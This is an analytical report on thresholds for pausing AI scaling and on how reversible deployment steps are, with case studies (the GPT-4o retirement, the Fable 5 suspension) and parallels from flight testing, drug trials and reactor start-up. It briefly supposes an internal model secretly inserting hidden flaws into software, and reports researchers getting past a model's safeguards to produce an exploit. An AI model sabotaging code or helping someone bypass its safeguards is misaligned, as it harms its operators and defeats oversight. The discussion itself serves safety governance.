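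Capability is closer to the danger, but a developer can only measure it after training at least part of the model. Estimated risk, meaning likelihood combined with severity, is closer still, and the stopping formula uses it as an input. But Raman and colleagues expect estimates for rare catastrophes to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Verbal estimates are even harder to use. Anthropic reports that one kind of severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader cannot tell from these phrases whether the combined risk is above or below 4.3 percent, or whether two experts who accept them have the same probability in mind.

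A threshold based on an incident requires no estimate, because the incident has already happened. But by then someone has been harmed, and the only buffer left is the difference between that incident and a worse one.

Raman and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and the four suit different purposes. Compute can determine when tests are due, as it did in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Capability results can determine which safeguards a model needs. A risk estimate, with its range, should inform the decision to stop, and incidents can force a halt when the other measures have missed the danger. The arrangement works only if any one measure is enough to stop the work. If a developer may wait until all four indicate danger, the slowest determines when the work stops.

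### Whether to pause early or late

Karnofsky has argued, with hindsight, that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a pause at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one. He thinks that with the early pause, researchers would have missed many opportunities for useful alignment work and the world would have learned less about AI, with almost no reduction in the risk of catastrophe. This is an argument against a low threshold, because the models of 2023 were very unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous and later models gave researchers more to study.

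A critic of if-then commitments answered that he had never thought a short pause in 2023 would be useful on its own, and would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Ideally, he would stop development at roughly the capabilities he expects AI to have in early 2027. But he sees no prospect of governments agreeing on a global pause within a year, so he thinks they should start slowing development as soon as possible, through measures such as legal liability, taxes on AI chips or a moratorium on new data centres.

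The two are therefore closer on the ideal moment to stop than they seem, and they differ more on response time. A company may need two months to act on a test, but an international agreement could take years. If it took two years, and capability doubled every four months, the growth part of the buffer would be a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If danger began at tasks of 160 hours, governments would have to begin when models could handle tasks of two and a half hours.

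A trigger that early is better suited to starting negotiations than to stopping training. Governments could agree on an early trigger for preparing a pause and a later one for the pause itself, which would keep most of the learning that Karnofsky wants to protect. The critic doubts that this can work, because he has seen no workable proposal for connecting capability tests to law. Karnofsky replies that California's SB-53 and the EU's code of practice for AI already contain significant elements of the conditional approach, whereas explicit attempts to slow AI down have made no progress. No government has yet received a test result under SB-53 or the code that obliges it to act, and until one does, the response time in the formula is a guess.

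## Which steps in scaling can be undone

A trigger that fires late does less damage if the developer can undo the step. "Reversible" can mean that somebody can switch the model off, that somebody can repair the harm it has done, or that everyone can return to their earlier strategic position. The first can be true when the other two are false. A company can shut down a model that helped a criminal steal a hospital's records, but the criminal keeps the records, and rival companies still know that such a model is possible.

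Reversibility weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting a year for a test was worth 6.64 and going ahead at once was worth 1.6. Suppose the developer can notice the danger after taking the step and withdraw the model in time to prevent a share r of the harm. Going ahead at once is then worth 9.6 − 8(1 − r), and waiting is worth 8.64 − 2(1 − r), so going ahead is better if r exceeds 84 percent. Even if the developer has a 90 percent chance of noticing the danger, a 90 percent chance of then switching the model off, and can still prevent 90 percent of the harm at that point, r is only 73 percent.

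### What each stage leaves behind

The table gives rough judgements about each stage. The times assume that the off switch works, which OpenAI's did not in September 2026.

| Step | Who can stop it, and how fast | Cost of stopping | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, within hours | Computing time and a delay | What the staff learned |
| Internal use | The developer, within hours | Slower research | Code, results and later models that the model helped to make |
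| Limited release | The developer, within hours | Interrupted work for a few customers | Answers that testers saved |
| General release | The developer, or a government through it, within about a day | Lost sales and interrupted work for many customers | Saved answers, and rival models trained on them |
| Published weights | Nobody | Not applicable | Every copy |
| Stolen weights | Nobody reliably, though police may seize copies they find | A search with no certain end | Any copy that nobody has found |
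| Published or leaked methods | Nobody | Not applicable | Knowledge that rivals can build into their own models |

A training run comes closest to being reversible in all three senses, because the developer can stop it and delete the weights. But the model may already have done damage during tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A developer can switch off a model that is used only internally, but the work the model has done remains. If staff discover after six months that it has been putting hidden flaws into the company's software, they have to check six months of code. They may also have to distrust any newer model that it helped to train. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build later ones, which gives staff some time to find such a problem first.

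With a limited release, the developer knows who has used the model and can ask them what they did with it, but after a general release it usually can't. Rivals can also gain some of a public model's ability by training their own models on its answers, without stealing the weights.

Governments could still make a published model harder to use if it is among the largest, because these need expensive hardware and governments could press cloud companies not to run it. That would not recall any copies of the weights. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know about the theft. Methods are the hardest to take back, since a departing employee can remember them, but they are slower to cause harm because whoever receives them still needs chips, data and skilled staff.

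### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed at least eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old conversations reopened in the nearest version of GPT-5. OpenAI removed the models to spare people from choosing among a confusing list, a reason that had little to do with safety.

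Many users were furious when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. About a day after the removal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the decision not to keep offering it "a miss" (TechBriefly, 2025). OpenAI had never stopped running GPT-4o for outside software developers, which presumably made it easy to restore.

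OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and users more control over tone, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep it inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

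OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off immediately in both cases, but could not keep it off until the company had built a substitute and most users had moved, which took about six months. A clear safety reason might have made OpenAI more willing to resist the complaints in August 2025. It might also have made the conflict harder, because OpenAI had admitted days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that people can grow so attached to an emotionally attuned model that they oppose its withdrawal. The users most affected by the flaw may therefore have been those who most wanted the model back.

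*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the campaign to save the model. Of these, 27 percent showed a personal bond with it, and 6 percent showed both a bond and a practical dependence. People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so these figures don't show how many people would resist a withdrawal.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

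Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered that foreign nationals be barred from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

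The cause was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

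Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if its tests were right, the suspension removed very little danger, because an attacker could have switched to another model. Withdrawing a model removes only the danger it adds beyond that of the best model still available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The restored product is slightly less convenient than before because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

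Nobody reported serious harm from Fable's three days in service, so we can't tell from this case whether anyone could have repaired such harm. Anthropic kept customers' Fable data for 30 days, which would have helped it trace misuse. Investigators could use that data to work out whom to warn, but they couldn't retrieve an exploit that a user had already copied.

### Dependence, investment and copying

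Within three days, some people had built work around Fable. A ServeTheHome writer's software project stopped when the model disappeared, because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how far they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep operating without them.

Earlier evidence suggests that dependence was once weak. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studies software developers after Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT, cites a previous study of the same event. That study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work over a short period, and less experienced users even improved. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports gaps in the working practices of knowledge workers who went four days without language models. Neither result is much evidence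 of how a company would cope if it had cut staff or rebuilt its software around a model. Such a company might manage without the model for four days but not for six months.

Investment also makes it harder to stop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expects investors to put in money gradually, checking what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to put in more. This is a form of staged scaling, but strong sales can justify the next investment whatever the safety tests found. Epoch also expects larger projects to take longer from start to finished product, so a developer has to commit to a data centre well before it can test the model it will train there. If the test goes badly, the developer still owes its lenders and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work in 2026 despite this pressure, but most of those halts lasted only weeks.

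Copying undermines the third kind of reversibility. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose capability, F_B, rises partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from a leader with capability F:

growth of F_B per month = own research + δ(F − F_B).

With Gan's value for δ, about 0.106, the spread of knowledge alone would halve the follower's gap with the leader in six and a half months. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from this spread. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate any real rival's speed.

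In this model, the spread depends on how capable the leader's system is, not on whether anyone can currently use it, so copying continues after the system is switched off. This assumption is reasonable for ideas that have already got out, but too pessimistic for copying from a model's answers, which stops when the model is switched off. If the leader stops advancing, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so in Gan's scenario the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

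### Compute that accumulates during a pause

Chips keep arriving while a developer pauses, so its next step may be larger than the one it postponed. People call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were free to. The main uncertainty is whether a developer that resumes would continue at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

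The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 17 percent during a six-week delay like Anthropic's, fourfold in a year, and about a thousandfold in five years.

The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much of a pause a developer could lose in this way. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with its square root and so doubles every year, apart from the extra help that better models give. Suppose the developer pauses for the first 12 months. It finishes at the month T when it has done as much research as it would have done in 18 months without the pause:

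2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

The solution is T = 23.2 months. A 12-month pause therefore delays the end by about five months, because the developer makes up the other seven by moving faster afterwards.

Whether the faster pace is dangerous depends on whether the risk comes from state hazard, which accrues for every month that a model of a given ability is in use, or step hazard, which accrues with each gain in ability. In the scenario, the early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the developer waits while its model is still fairly harmless and then spends less time at the more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because a more dangerous model stays in use during the wait. Both results assume that a given gain in ability is equally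 dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. If the same gain is more dangerous when it happens quickly, because people have less time to notice problems, even the early pause could increase the risk.

In Gan's model, if leader and follower both pause while their compute keeps growing, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years, although the capability gap has not changed. A longer pause therefore leaves less time to respond if one side secretly resumes.

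There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, the nearest cases are land speed records, which caught up partially and briefly, and perhaps the US navy between the world wars. This is useful evidence against treating overhang as a law of technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because few other technologies depend so much on an input that keeps improving for other customers during a pause.

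Compute might also grow more slowly if developers stopped buying it for training. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the supply of inputs responds to demand from AI developers. A commenter on that post replies that video games originally paid for much of the hardware, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. Chip purchases would also depend on the design of the pause. Under one option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would use all their compute to run models for customers. This would protect their income, making a pause easier to bear, but it would also give them a reason to keep buying chips.

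Progress depends on more than hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats growth in time horizons as proportional to growth in compute, including compute used for experiments as well as training. If that is right, a developer that stops experiments as well as training during a pause will resume with more chips but without the better methods it would have discovered, so it should catch up only partly.

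The post against the overhang argument also distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm because of overhang from the claim that it helps less than its supporters hope. People often confuse the two. The 23.2-month result supports the second claim, but the first needs the further assumption about rapid gains, which nobody has measured.

A developer can also limit how much it scales up after a pause, which a rule about when to end the pause doesn't cover. If it must stop and test after every fourfold increase in compute, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required for effective compute, a thousandfold increase takes five steps instead of one.

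### The next step and the last one

Staged scaling lets a developer decide whether to take the next step, but it does not undo the steps already taken. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm whose level of technology can rise or stay the same but never fall. If the firm gets bad news about the level it has already reached, it can stop there but cannot go back. That assumption is too strict for an AI model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off, but it fits published weights and copied methods well. A developer that stops at its sixth hold point avoids the exposure that the sixth step would add but keeps whatever exposure remains from the first five.

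Developers can make individual steps more reversible, most importantly by keeping the weights closed and protecting them from theft. Nobody can switch off a model once its weights have been released or stolen. Limiting access also helps, particularly if the developer knows who its users are. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied with the June order without disabling Fable for everyone.

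A rehearsed shutdown would show whether the developer can shut a model down and who would suffer if it did. The four-day diary study was in effect a small rehearsal, because it exposed gaps in people's work that they might otherwise have found during a real withdrawal. A developer could run a similar rehearsal with its own staff before a model's general release, and ask large customers to use an older model for a day.

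That older model has to be available and good enough to use. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because the model was still running, and Fable's users could fall back on Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 did some work badly. Keeping old models in service takes chips that could run newer ones, so a developer under commercial pressure will want to retire them. Retiring the old model soon after a release makes the new one harder to withdraw during the period when the developer knows least about it.

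## Staged testing of aircraft, drugs and reactors

Testers cannot undo an air crash, a poisoning or damage to a reactor, so they raise an aircraft's speed, a drug's dose or a reactor's power in steps. They compare each result with a prediction and stop if the two disagree. All three fields have worked this way for decades, and accidents have exposed weaknesses in each.

### Expanding an aircraft's flight envelope

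An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. Test crews enlarge a new aircraft's envelope by "build-up". They start with the least hazardous and best documented conditions and move in steps towards the most demanding ones, according to a US Naval Test Pilot School manual cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

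One danger at high speed is flutter, in which the airflow amplifies a vibration of the wings, tail or control surfaces until something breaks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) describes how manufacturers look for it. Engineers first calculate how each kind of vibration should behave as speed rises. They shake the complete aircraft on the ground to check the calculation, and sometimes test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

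In flight, the crew holds a steady speed and sets the structure vibrating, for example by moving the control surfaces. Sensors measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. At a damping of 0.03, a value often assumed for the structure alone, each swing is about 9 percent smaller than the one before. At zero damping the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows.

The crew repeats the measurement at a higher speed, and engineers extend the trend to estimate the speed at which damping would reach zero. Certification tests typically use this extrapolation, as Kim (2026) notes in *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements*, but it is slow and expensive because it takes many tests in different conditions. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs lists four other ways to predict the flutter speed, including one that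 combines flight data with a theoretical model.

Suppose an aircraft's design dive speed, the highest speed its designers allow for, is 400 knots. The FAA requires the aircraft to be free from flutter up to 15 percent above that, or 460 knots. The table shows invented measurements.

| Speed (knots) | Measured damping | Flutter speed predicted from the last two points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.09 | |
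| 320 | 0.08 | 480 |
| 340 | 0.07 | 480 |
| 360 | 0.05 | 410 |

The aircraft is still safe at 360 knots, but engineers expected a damping of 0.06, and the new trend puts flutter well inside the required margin. They should find out why before anyone flies at 380. The Flight Test Safety Committee, an independent industry group, recommends in its presentation *The Basics of Risk Management in Flight Testing of Complex Aircraft* that crews compare the data in real time with both the limits and the expected results, because a result can be well within limits and still show that the prediction is wrong.

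The FAA regulation requires "a proper margin of damping" and no "large and rapid reduction" in damping as the aircraft approaches its top test speed, but the agency's guidance sets no minimum damping for flight tests. If engineers can't see a clear trend, they have to add test points until they are reasonably confident that damping is not about to collapse. Crews don't fly into the extra 15 percent speed margin, so the evidence for that part comes from calculation and models. Aerodynamic forces rise with the square of speed, so a 15 percent margin in speed is a 32 percent margin in force.

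Flight crews and ground engineers also agree beforehand on the words that start and stop a test. In the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, the ground radio operator says "cleared for" and names the next test point when the crew needs permission for safety or technical reasons. Either side can call "knock it off" to end a test by normal means when it no longer yields useful data. "Abort", said three times, means the crew must return to safe conditions as soon as possible.

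The radio operator may also call an abort if critical data drop out and nobody on the ground can confirm the flight is safe. Losing data is therefore enough to stop a dangerous test, even if nothing appears wrong with the aircraft. The Flight Test Safety Committee has another call, "push", for when an aircraft exceeds an agreed angle to the airflow during a test. The crew must then immediately lower the nose and gain speed.

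### The Gulfstream crash at Roswell

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a business jet that the FAA had not yet certified, crashed during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers. They were testing take-offs with one engine idling. Like flutter tests, these tests relied on build-up and on a predicted limit.

The limit was on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, and near the ground it stalls at a smaller angle. Gulfstream predicted that the wing would stall at 13.1 degrees near the ground and set the stick shaker, which shakes the pilots' controls as a warning, to start at 12.3. The right wing stalled at about 11.2 degrees, so the prediction was off by about 1.9 degrees, more than twice the 0.8-degree buffer Gulfstream had left.

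The wing had stalled in the same way twice before. In November 2010 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The test team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test immediately. Later analysis found that the wing had stalled at an angle of attack of 11.6 degrees, below the 12.2 degrees predicted at the time.

In another incident, on 14 March 2011, the pilots thought in the cockpit that the aircraft had stalled. The lead test engineer and a senior test pilot then reviewed the data. They ruled out a stall because the angle of attack had stayed about 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall angle, although this measurement contradicted the prediction. They instead blamed a sideways disturbance made worse by a disabled control system.

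A week before that second event, Gulfstream had raised the stick shaker's setting from 85 to 90 percent of the aircraft's usable range of angles because warnings were interrupting tests. The March stall began at about 86 percent. At the old setting, the shaker would have gone off at roughly the moment the wing stalled, making the other explanation harder to believe.

The target speeds were also too low. Gulfstream set a target of 135 knots at 35 feet above the runway, because a higher speed would need a longer runway and it had promised customers a 6,000-foot take-off. It based the target on the lowest speed that regulations allowed, without checking that the aircraft could achieve it. In the 11 take-offs before the crash that day, the aircraft exceeded its targets by 4 to 12 knots. The team kept changing how the pilot raised the nose, with shorter and shorter pauses, when it should have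 questioned the target. After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the speed as 150 knots.

The NTSB found that Gulfstream also lacked adequate control gates, points at which a manager checks that earlier work is complete before the next phase begins. Earlier flights had measured the lowest speed at which the aircraft could lift off, and those results could have exposed the error. But the lead test engineer finished a draft report on them only about a week before the crash, and the group that calculated the target speeds had not analysed the data.

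He had also told the crew to stop a test if the nose rose to 11 degrees during the initial take-off. The written test instructions didn't include this limit, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers disagreed about when it applied. Nobody on the ground had the job of watching it. An engineer there remarked on an earlier run that the nose was a little high, but the crew said this was part of the new technique and continued.

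Gulfstream decided for itself when to continue, because the FAA has little or no direct role in a manufacturer's development flights. Two days before the crash, the FAA rejected a request to split a set of tests and called the schedule "overly aggressive". Gulfstream later denied that schedule pressure contributed to the accident, but conceded that its ambitious timetable might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions.

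Under the Naval Test Pilot School manual, a result like the November roll stops the evaluation until somebody has analysed and explained it. After the crash, Gulfstream suspended these take-off tests until December 2011 and adopted a similar rule. The team now compares each test with a computer simulation on site, and stops if it cannot immediately identify and correct the cause of a difference. The FAA certified the G650 in September 2012.

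### From animal doses to the first volunteers

A drug trial also starts well below the dose that developers hope to reach. In guidance published in 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration set out a standard way to choose the first dose for healthy volunteers. Researchers find the highest dose that causes no observed harm in each of several animal species. They convert each dose to a human equivalent using body surface area, dividing a rat's dose per kilogram by 6.2 and a dog's by 1.8. They normally take the lowest result and divide it by at least 10.

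If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram and dogs tolerate 10, the equivalent human doses are 8.1 and 5.6 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing the lower dose by 10 gives a starting dose of 0.56 milligrams per kilogram, or about 33 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person.

Volunteers usually enter the trial in small groups, or cohorts. With sentinel dosing, one person gets the drug and another gets a placebo before the rest of the cohort gets anything. Doctors watch these two for a set period, often at least a day, and dose the others only if nothing alarming happens. A committee of the trial's doctors and its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) reviews the whole cohort before raising the dose. Regulators and an ethics committee approve the plan beforehand, but they don't normally approve each increase.

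### Rules for raising the dose

Cancer researchers accept more serious side effects because their patients are already very ill and may benefit from a higher dose. Many trials use the "3+3" rule, in which doctors give three patients the same dose and count how many have a side effect serious enough to limit the dose.

- If none of the three does, the next cohort gets a higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of these has a serious side effect.
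- If two or more of the patients at a dose do, the trial stops going up and doctors usually recommend the dose below.

Suppose investigators plan to test doses of 10, 20, 40 and 80 milligrams. None of the first three patients has a serious side effect at 10 milligrams. At 20, one of three does, so three more patients get 20, and none of them has a serious side effect. At 40, two of three do. The investigators stop the trial and recommend 20 milligrams, because six patients, the required minimum, have received that dose.

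With only three to six patients at each dose, chance has a large influence. If a dose causes a serious side effect in a share p of patients, the rule moves past it with probability

(1 − p)³ × [1 + 3p(1 − p)²].

The first factor is the chance that none of the first three patients has a serious side effect. The bracket adds the cases in which one of the first three has a serious side effect and none of the next three does.

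| True rate of serious side effects | Chance that the trial raises the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule has about a one-in-six chance of passing a dose that seriously harms half of patients, and a nearly 10 percent chance of stopping too early at a dose that harms only one in ten.

Statisticians have developed model-based rules that combine the results from all the doses. The best known is the continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed in 1990. A simple version starts with several possible curves for how side effects increase with dose, and updates the probability of each curve after each cohort's results.

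| Dose | Mild curve | Middle curve | Severe curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0.3% | 5% | 22% |
| 20 mg | 1.4% | 12% | 35% |
| 40 mg | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 80 mg | 16% | 40% | 63% |

Suppose doctors consider the three curves equally likely at first, want the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to 25 percent, and never skip a dose level. With the results from the earlier example, the model also keeps the second cohort of three at 20 milligrams. After one of six patients has a serious side effect at that dose, the model estimates a rate of 28 percent at 40 milligrams, so the dose goes up. After two of three patients have serious side effects at 40 milligrams, the model gives the middle and severe curves about equal probability and estimates a rate of 37 percent at that dose, so the dose goes back to 20.

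Both rules choose 20 milligrams here, but they give different estimates of the risk at that dose. One in six patients had a bad result, which is 17 percent, whereas the model estimates 23 percent because the bad results at 40 milligrams make the severe curve more likely. The model uses scarce data better than the 3+3 rule does, provided that the drug's true risk resembles one of its curves. If the risk rises much more suddenly than in any of them, the model can be overconfident and recommend a harmful increase in dose.

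### Larger trials and data monitoring boards

Phase I trials set the dose and test for common side effects, usually in 20 to 100 participants. Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works and may include several hundred people with the disease. Phase III trials often compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. Each phase can reveal harms too rare for the previous one to detect. If a drug seriously harms one person in 500, the chance of finding no cases is 90 percent in a trial that gives it to 50 people and 2 percent in one that gives it to 2,000.

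In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians examines the results while the trial is running. Its members can see which patients got the drug and which got the comparison treatment, which the sponsor and the treating doctors normally can't. They may recommend stopping because the drug is harmful, clearly better than the comparison treatment, or because the trial is unlikely to produce an answer. The sponsor makes the final decision, though ignoring such a recommendation would be hard to defend.

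A board that checks a trial's results repeatedly is more likely to be misled by chance. If it tests a useless drug five times, using the usual 5 percent standard for significance each time, the chance of at least one false success is about 14 percent. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit early on. Under one common rule, they recommend stopping for benefit before the planned end only if chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 trials. They usually accept weaker evidence when recommending a stop for harm.

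### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The German company TeGenero had developed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Within hours, all six were critically ill with a severe immune reaction and failing organs. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

TeGenero had been more cautious than the standard method required. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, which corresponds to about 16 in people. The standard method would have divided that by 10, allowing a starting dose of 1.6, but the men got 0.1. Researchers later found that the monkeys were a poor guide because some of their immune cells lack the molecule that TGN1412 attaches to in humans.

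A calculation based on how the antibody works would have warned against that dose. In a man weighing 70 kilograms, it comes to 7 milligrams in about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. Half of the target molecules are occupied at a concentration of about 1.9, so the share occupied was

18.7 / (18.7 + 1.9) ≈ 91 percent.

To occupy only 10 percent, the dose would have had to be about 90 times lower, or roughly 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

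The doctors also dosed the men about ten minutes apart, but the reaction took around an hour to appear. If they had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would have discovered the danger after harming one man instead of six.

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency published guidance on first-in-human trials that addressed both problems. For higher-risk drugs, the agency told researchers to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people and the highest dose that did animals no harm, and normally to start from the lower of the two. It also asked them to leave an interval between dosing the first volunteers and to justify its length.

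The next disaster came much later in a trial. BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Volunteers in Rennes, France, had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm. Successive groups of other volunteers had taken 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams a day for ten days, also without serious harm. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 milligrams a day.

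One of the six men fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose before learning how serious his condition was. He died on 17 January, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. The fifth dose had brought each man's total to 250 milligrams. No earlier cohort had taken more than 200, the amount the previous cohort received over ten days. The timing may be a coincidence, but if total exposure caused the harm, that would help explain why a single dose of 100 milligrams had appeared safe.

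An expert committee appointed by the French medicines agency criticised the size of the last dose increase, which was 2.5-fold after a series of doublings. It also noted that much smaller doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely. A higher dose could therefore do little more to the intended target but could still affect others. In 2017 a laboratory study found that the drug acted on several other enzymes, but nobody has proved that this caused the injuries.

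The European agency revised its guidance in 2017. Researchers now have to set a maximum dose or exposure in advance, justify exceeding the level that saturates the drug's target, and extend the precautions to trials with repeated doses. The guidance also says that dosing should stop after one serious adverse reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort. A sponsor that wants to resume must ask the regulator to approve a change to the trial. Under these rules, staff would have withheld the sixth doses after the first man fell ill, provided they heard about it in time.

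### Bringing a reactor to full power

Under US nuclear quality rules, work may not continue past a mandatory hold point without the consent of a designated representative. Regulatory Guide 1.68 from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the tests for a new reactor into fuel loading, first criticality, low-power tests and power ascension.

A reactor is critical when each fission, the splitting of an atom, leads on average to exactly one more. When this average, k, is below 1, a chain reaction dies out, but neutrons from a small source multiply before they disappear, so a detector's count is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k). The count doubles each time the reactor moves halfway to criticality. Operators plot the inverse of the count, which falls to zero as k approaches 1.

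Suppose operators approach criticality by diluting the boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water. The neutron count is 100 at 1,600 parts per million and 200 at 1,400. The inverse of the count has halved, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero, which marks criticality, at 1,200. On that line, the count at 1,300 should be 400. If it is 600, a line through the last two points reaches zero at 1,250. The reactor is closer to criticality than predicted, and operators should stop diluting until they understand why.

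Fuel loading also has a numerical stopping rule. In the usual procedure for Westinghouse reactors, workers stop if a single step unexpectedly doubles the neutron count on all responding detectors or raises it fivefold on any one of them.

After a reactor first sustains a chain reaction, operators keep it below about 5 percent of full power while they measure how strongly the control rods absorb neutrons and how the reaction responds to temperature. They compare each result with a prediction made before the test. For example, the industry's standard calls for a review if a group of control rods absorbs about 15 percent more or less than predicted.

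Operators then raise power to a series of plateaus, typically 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. At each one, they hold the reactor steady, map where in the core the heat is coming from, and test how the plant responds to disturbances such as a sudden loss of electrical load. They then check whether the next plateau will be safe. For example, the limit for the hottest part of the fuel might be 2.4 times the core's average output at full power. If that part produces 2.6 times the core average at the 50 percent plateau, it should reach 1.95 times the full-power average at 75 percent, which is allowed, but 2.6 times at full power, which is not. The reactor can go up to 75 percent, but no higher, while engineers look for the cause.

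Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which Southern Nuclear operates, shows how long this takes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC finds that the plant meets the conditions for loading fuel |
| October 2022 | Workers load 157 fuel assemblies |
| 6 March 2023 | First criticality |
| About 1 April 2023 | First electricity to the grid |
| 29 May 2023 | Full power for the first time |
| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation |

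The reactor took 12 weeks to go from first criticality to full power, and nine more to enter service. Tests before criticality revealed a vibrating pipe in the cooling system, and a faulty generator seal caused a delay in the final weeks. The NRC's finding in August let Southern Nuclear begin. The company then reviewed its own test results and moved to the next level while NRC inspectors watched.

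### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

Operators also raise power in steps when they increase the output of an old reactor. In December 2001 the NRC allowed Exelon to raise the power of its two reactors at Quad Cities, Illinois, by 17.8 percent. Unit 2 reached the new level in March 2002. In June, its steam began to carry too much moisture. A plate had broken off the steam dryer, a large steel structure inside the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine.

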